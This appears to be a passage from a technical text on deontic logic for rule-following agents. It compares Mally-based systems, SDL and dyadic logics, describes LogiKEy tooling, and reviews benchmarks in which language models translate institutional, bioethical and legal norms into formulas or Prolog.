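The robot's principles of obligation come from Ernst Mally's system of 1926, the one in which whatever ought to be so is so. Lokhorst kept Mally's principles and varied the base logic, which fixes what "not", "and" and "implies" mean. Mally uses a constant u for whatever is unconditionally obligatory, and "A requires B" means that A implies OB. He has five principles:

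1. If A requires B, and B implies C, then A requires C.
2. If A requires B and A requires C, then A requires B and C together.
3. A requires B exactly when it is obligatory that A implies B.
4. u is obligatory.
5. u does not require not-u.

Lokhorst tried seven base logics. In the strict one, "A implies B" means that A cannot be true without B. Łukasiewicz's logic (Ł) has infinitely many degrees of truth. In intuitionistic logic (H), A does not follow from not-not-A. In the relevant logic R, "A implies B" holds only when A has some bearing on B, and RM, RM3 and KR each add axioms to R. Lokhorst tested four formulas, using the program Prover9 to search for proofs and Mace4 and MaGIC to search for countermodels. "Yes" in the table means that the formula is provable.

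| Formula | Wanted? | Strict | Ł | H | R | RM | RM3 | KR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → OA | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| OA → A | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| O(A ∨ B) → (OA ∨ OB) | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| OA → ¬O¬A (axiom D) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Only KR gives the wanted answer in every row. Anyone who relies on the table should consult the erratum that the journal published to the article, though readers can check several entries by hand.

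Mally's principle 3 explains most of the first row. When A is substituted for B, A → OA holds exactly when O(A → A) does. In Ł and H, everything implies a logical truth, so u implies A → A. Since u is obligatory, A → A is obligatory too by principle 1, and so whatever is the case is obligatory by principle 3. Prover9 derived the same result from the strict base. The argument fails in R because u may have nothing to do with A and so doesn't imply A → A.

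A similar argument leads from OA to A. Suppose A is obligatory but false. In most logics, a false statement implies anything, so A implies not-u. Not-u is then obligatory, which conflicts with principle 5, so A is not false. In H, it doesn't follow that A is true. H therefore avoids the second unwanted formula, OA → A, but not the first. We can confirm that OA → A doesn't follow from the principles in H by reading O as "not not". All five principles are then true in H, but OA → A becomes the inference from not-not-A to A, which is not valid in H.

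R loses axiom D for the same reason that paraconsistent logics tolerate conflicts. Two opposed duties combine into a duty to do A and not-A. If a contradiction implied everything, this duty would lead to a clash with principle 5, so opposed duties would be impossible. In R a contradiction doesn't imply everything, so opposed duties are possible. KR is R plus the principle that a contradiction implies everything.

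The result depends heavily on which formulas the designer wants. If she wants an agent to cope with conflicting duties, she won't insist on D, and R passes as well. If she counts D as a defect, R passes and KR fails. KR is also less practical because no program can decide for every formula whether KR proves it. Lokhorst remarks that waiting forever for an answer would be fatal for a robot on a battlefield or in a hospital. His four formulas didn't cause an endless wait, though Prover9 needed several hours for some proofs of about a hundred lines in Ł.

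SDL passes all four tests without this effort. The three-world model that introduced SDL refutes every unwanted formula at w1. The agent discloses a record there, but disclosure isn't obligatory, so A → OA fails. Not disclosing is obligatory but doesn't happen, so OA → A fails. "Notify or don't notify" is obligatory although neither half is, so the third formula fails. D holds because of seriality. But the non-normal logic E with D also passes, even though it can't derive a ban on disclosing Ms. Vega's record from a ban on disclosing any record. The four formulas that revealed the flaws in Mally's system are therefore too few to choose between its successors.

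### One set of tools for many logics

In 2020, Christoph Benzmüller, Xavier Parent and Leendert van der Torre presented LogiKEy, which lets designers compare logics without building a separate prover for each one. It translates each logic into higher-order logic, a language that can make general statements about properties as well as individual things. Existing tools for higher-order logic then work for all of them.

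The translation uses the models of each logic. A sentence such as "the agent discloses a record" becomes a property that some worlds have and others lack. For SDL, the engineer defines O in one line, using the acceptable worlds. She adds seriality as an axiom and defines a formula as valid if it holds at every world. To switch to E, she drops seriality and rewrites the line for O to use lists of propositions. For Hansson's conditional obligations, she defines O(B/A) with a ranking of worlds. The definitions of "and", "or" and "not" stay the same.

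The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL can then check proofs in any of these logics. Its tool Sledgehammer passes problems to automatic provers, and Nitpick searches for countermodels. The engineer can also test a general principle, such as that OA and O¬A exclude each other for every A, because higher-order logic can express "for every A" directly.

The drawback is that higher-order logic is undecidable, so the general tools may find neither a proof nor a countermodel, whereas a dedicated SDL checker always finishes eventually. For very simple norms, the engineer needs neither kind of tool. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* proves that reasoning in its fragment, where duties and bans apply only to atomic acts, reduces to classical propositional logic, so an ordinary satisfiability solver can handle it.

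Here is a test sheet the clinic might use. P is Goble's logic, which lacks D and aggregation, and E has none of the optional principles. The letter d stands for disclosing a record, k for deleting the backups, m for mailing a letter, p for phoning, n for notifying the patient, e for erasing her record and t for "today is Tuesday".

| Formula | Wanted? | SDL | P | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Od ∧ O¬d) → Ok | No | Proved | Refuted | Refuted |
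| On → O(n ∨ e) | No | Proved | Proved | Refuted |
| (O(m ∨ p) ∧ O¬p) → Om | Yes | Proved | Refuted | Refuted |
| O¬d → O¬(d ∧ t) | Yes | Proved | Proved | Refuted |

Each logic gets two formulas right, so the engineer has to weigh the mistakes by their effects at the clinic. If a separate check has removed all conflicts from the list, SDL's error in the top row can't occur, and "notify or erase" is harmless in a monitor that tests only the written norms. SDL is clearly the better choice for such a monitor. For an agent that must keep working during a conflict, the top row matters most.

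### Four logics and 103 problems

The test sheet starts from norms already written as formulas. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) had language models write the formulas and compared four logics to see which worked best. These were first-order logic, KD (another name for SDL) and two dyadic logics, Åqvist's, which is based on a ranking of worlds, and Carmo and Jones's, which covers actual and ideal duties.

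The 103 problems each consist of premises, a hypothesis and an explanation of how the premises support the hypothesis. Forty-seven are from bioethics. In one, a patient refuses a simple treatment that would save his life, but a high fever has left him severely confused. The other premises are that one should respect people's autonomy and that promoting their wellbeing is good. The hypothesis is that one ought to give the treatment, and the explanation is that a confused refusal isn't an autonomous decision, so there is no longer a reason against treating him.

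A language model first translates the problem into formulas. Software checks their syntax and consistency, and Isabelle tries to prove the hypothesis from the premises and the explanation. If the proof fails, the model receives the failed step and rewrites the explanation, up to three times. The models were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V1.

| Logic | Problems solved (DeepSeek / GPT-4o) | Syntax errors | Average repairs before success | Average seconds per success |
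|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 42.72% / 39.81% | 3.9% / 2.9% | 0.91 / 0.83 | 109.0 / 103.7 |
| KD | 76.70% / 77.67% | 7.8% / 1.9% | 0.43 / 0.60 | 65.3 / 58.8 |
| Åqvist | 60.19% / 51.46% | 16.5% / 12.6% | 0.60 / 0.64 | 69.5 / 65.3 |
| Carmo and Jones | 61.17% / 74.76% | 19.4% / 5.8% | 0.65 / 0.71 | 60.2 / 49.8 |

(The paper prints "6019.0" for Åqvist's logic with DeepSeek. The results by type of problem add up to 62 out of 103, which is 60.19%.)

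KD with GPT-4o solved the most problems, 80, but Carmo and Jones's logic solved only three fewer. The results by type, converted here from percentages to numbers of problems, are more informative.

| Type of problem (number) | First-order | KD | Åqvist | Carmo and Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical logic (5) | 5 / 4 | 5 / 4 | 5 / 4 | 4 / 3 |
| Common sense (10) | 9 / 8 | 7 / 5 | 7 / 6 | 4 / 5 |
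| Default assumptions (17) | 9 / 12 | 14 / 13 | 10 / 11 | 9 / 15 |
| Obligation, permission, necessity (24) | 14 / 11 | 21 / 22 | 15 / 14 | 15 / 15 |
| Bioethics (47) | 7 / 6 | 32 / 36 | 25 / 18 | 31 / 39 |

With GPT-4o, Carmo and Jones's logic beat KD on bioethics and default assumptions, the problems closest to the clinic's. KD's lead came mainly from questions whose answers follow from its axioms, such as whether an obligatory act is also permitted. First-order logic did best on common sense and very badly on bioethics.

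Both models made far fewer syntax errors in KD than in the two dyadic logics, which is good evidence that the simpler notation is easier for them to write correctly. That gives the clinic a practical reason to prefer a weak logic if a language model will draft the formulas. Åqvist's logic may also have had a disadvantage unrelated to notation. Some of the problems count factual detachment as correct, but Åqvist's logic doesn't allow it, so a model using that logic has to reach the conclusion another way.

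The comparison with first-order logic is less fair because the first-order prompts asked for a detailed analysis of each sentence into events and participants, while the KD prompts asked for one letter per act. A model that writes "you give the treatment" as p has fewer pieces to connect in a proof. Syntax errors were rare in the first-order formulas, so difficulty in writing them doesn't explain the difference in results. An engineer could write first-order formulas with simple predicates, but this experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

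### What a successful proof shows

In this experiment, a model succeeds when Isabelle proves the hypothesis from the premises and the explanation, which the model may have rewritten. A model can therefore succeed by adding a doubtful premise. In the fever case, GPT-4o's first repair in KD added that one ought to treat if the benefit is the main consideration and the reason against treatment no longer applies. This comes close to assuming the verdict, but KD still failed on the problem. Carmo and Jones's logic succeeded after the model added that the duty to provide life-saving treatment takes precedence when a refusal isn't autonomous. A doctor might object that the patient had refused the same treatment in writing while healthy. Isabelle checks only whether the conclusion follows, so its proof doesn't address that objection.

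Every hypothesis also came with an explanation meant to support it. The experiment therefore tests whether a logic derives wanted conclusions, but not whether it blocks unwanted ones, so a logic that proves too much has an advantage. Three of Lokhorst's four formulas were meant to test whether a logic blocks unwanted conclusions. If the version of Carmo and Jones's logic in the experiment contains the rules from which Kjos-Hanssen derived absurd duties, some of its successes could be spurious. Farjami and colleagues don't report a check for this.

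For the same reason, KD's high score doesn't show that its verdicts are right when duties conflict or an agent has breached one. In the fever case, the model avoided a conflict in KD by writing "this is a reason to treat" as a propositional letter without the obligation operator O. This is a sensible way to keep the formulas consistent, but it leaves the weighing of reasons to whatever premises the model adds. If a model translated the clinic's norms in the way that creates a duty to send a false alarm after a leak, the formulas would still pass the consistency check, Isabelle would confirm that the agent must notify the patient, and the experiment would count this as a success.

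A better test would add hypotheses that don't follow and penalize any logic that proved them. It would also need newer models than GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V1. With a model that rarely makes syntax errors in any notation, KD would lose much of its advantage and still have its weaknesses.

### The rules of one institute

The bioethics problems were written to be difficult. An institution's ordinary rules may need a much weaker logic. In *PolicyKG*, Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya (2026) investigated how strong a logic such rules need. Their software extracted 443 rules from five Asian Institute of Technology policy documents, which total 81 pages and 1,663 sentences and cover subjects such as fees, accommodation, grievances and ethics. According to the corrected human labels, 308 of the rules are obligations, 75 are permissions and 60 are prohibitions.

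A small language model, Mistral 7B, labels each rule and translates it into first-order logic with the operators of SDL. "Students must register before classes begin" becomes "for every x, if x is a student, it is obligatory that x registers before classes". A fixed procedure then turns the formula into a database check. For this obligation, it checks that each student's entry contains at least one registration, and for a prohibition, that the entry contains no instance of the forbidden act.

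Kaewsawee and colleagues checked whether any rule needed more than first-order logic. A rule would need more if, for instance, it made a statement about all rules of a certain kind, or about chains of connections of any length. They searched all 443 rules for six such patterns and found none. One author also read the 92 rules for which the model had failed to produce a proper formula, and found that all of them could be written in first-order logic. The model had mostly failed on long sentences, lists, and clauses joined by "and" or "or".

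They found no cases among the 443 rules and calculate that the true share of such rules is at most 0.67%, at 95% confidence. They describe this as an audit finding for one set of documents, not a proof, and as a lower bound on how adequate first-order logic is. A rule could need a stronger logic without matching any of the six patterns. The manual reading covered only the failed translations, and the successful ones were bound to look first-order because the software required first-order formulas. The calculation also treats the rules as a random sample, but they all come from five documents from one institute.

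Even so, the finding is plausible for administrative rules, and it matches the clinic's experience that most norms have a simple form. But the audit tests only whether one can state a rule, not whether the formulas yield the right duties when rules conflict or someone breaks one. The registration example also hides a deadline inside the predicate "registers before classes", as the clinic's engineer could with the letter n.

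The institute's rules went beyond SDL mainly in their exceptions. For example, one rule lets the registrar waive a prerequisite for documented hardship. The software recorded 12 overrides of one rule by another, but only as notes attached to the database checks, so a later program would have to apply them. Kaewsawee and colleagues suggest a layer of defeasible deontic logic to do this. An engineer could write 12 overrides into the rules by hand, but would first have to be sure that the software had found them all.

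Misreading the rules was a more common problem. The model labelled 86.9% of rules correctly, but it identified only 49 of the 75 permissions and labelled 22 of the others as obligations. On a separate set of 200 clauses from leases, it missed almost all the permissions. Leases often use "shall be entitled to" when giving a tenant permission, and the model treated "shall" as a sign of a duty. If the clinic's handbook used the same phrase to permit the agent to share records with a specialist, this mistake would require the agent to share them. No choice of deontic logic would prevent this, because Od is a well-formed formula. A person who reads the list of derived duties would probably notice the mistake.

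### Language models as readers of rules

Larger models make different mistakes. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks about American federal taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. A model receives the rules and the facts of a case and must work out, for example, how much tax someone owes. It can answer directly or write a program for a solver to run in Prolog, a language for rules and facts.

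On the difficult subset, OpenAI's o3 got the best score for calculating tax, 44.4%, when it wrote Prolog without examples. On housing law, the best models scored about 47 out of 100 on a measure that balances yes and no answers, roughly what guessing would give. The prompt made a large difference on baggage fees, where o3 got 37.8% right when it answered directly, 18.5% when it wrote Prolog without examples and 90.8% when it wrote Prolog with examples.

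Dou and colleagues also classified the errors in Prolog programs for cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 all failed on every attempt. In housing law, over 93% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. In the tax calculations, the most common error was recording facts wrongly, such as a person's filing status, and in baggage fees it was arithmetic. Very few of these errors concern the logic of obligation. The tasks require reasoning about duties and permissions in a broad sense, but the programs contain no operator O, so the benchmark can't show whether SDL or a dyadic logic would do better. The results do suggest that an engineer who relies on a language model should spend more effort checking which rules and facts the model used than refining the axioms.

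Long rule books are hard to search, so Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools would help in a follow-up, *DAR*. They put the statute in a file and let models search it with ordinary commands and run calculations. The table gives accuracy on the difficult tax calculations, with the tools in their most elaborate setup.

| Model | Whole statute in the prompt | With tools |
|---|---|---|
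| GPT-5.1 | 54.3% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.3% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36% | 54% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 52.8% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 8.4% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 37.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.0% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 24.9% | 14.3% |

Two of the six open models in this table improved with tools, and one of them, Qwen3.5-397B, has the highest score of all. Dou and colleagues' conclusion that tools help frontier models and make weaker open models worse is therefore too simple. Some of the losses may reflect speed as much as judgment, since about a quarter of the open models' attempts in this setup ran past the ten-minute limit and counted as wrong.

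The scores are also unstable. The difficult set has only 35 tax calculations, so each one is worth almost three percentage points. GPT-5.1 scored 15.9% in the original benchmark when it answered directly and 54.3% in the follow-up, a bigger change than the tools produced for any model. The follow-up ran GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with their extended reasoning switched off, and newer models have since replaced most of those in the table. The figures are therefore a poor guide to what the best current system can do, but they do show that a designer should test the exact combination of model, prompt and tools she plans to use.

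Recognizing the facts that trigger a norm is a separate difficulty. In an experiment published in NLL2FR's *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Translating Natural Legal Language* (2025), Fungwacharakorn, Zin and Satoh had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite look for legally relevant facts in invented disputes about trade secrets and credit cards. The models did best with concrete facts and made more mistakes when a fact depended on its context or the description was short. At the clinic, a log can show a concrete fact such as whether the agent sent the file, but norm 4 obliges the agent to disclose whenever the request was lawful, which depends heavily on context.

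Sometimes the right answer is unclear. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) includes a problem about whether a birdwatcher who is permitted not to use binoculars is also permitted to use them. In SDL this doesn't follow, since the premise means only that using them isn't obligatory, and the rules might still forbid it. In everyday conversation most people would assume that she may do either, and the paper records both answers. One of the Qwen models gave the SDL answer.

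The clinic could easily run into this difference. If the handbook says that the agent need not send reminders on public holidays, the staff will assume that it still may. A faithful translation into SDL gives only P¬r, where r means "the agent sends reminders", so an agent that performs only acts it can prove permissible would send none on those days. The engineer should ask the compliance officer what she meant and, if the agent may choose whether to send reminders, add Pr.
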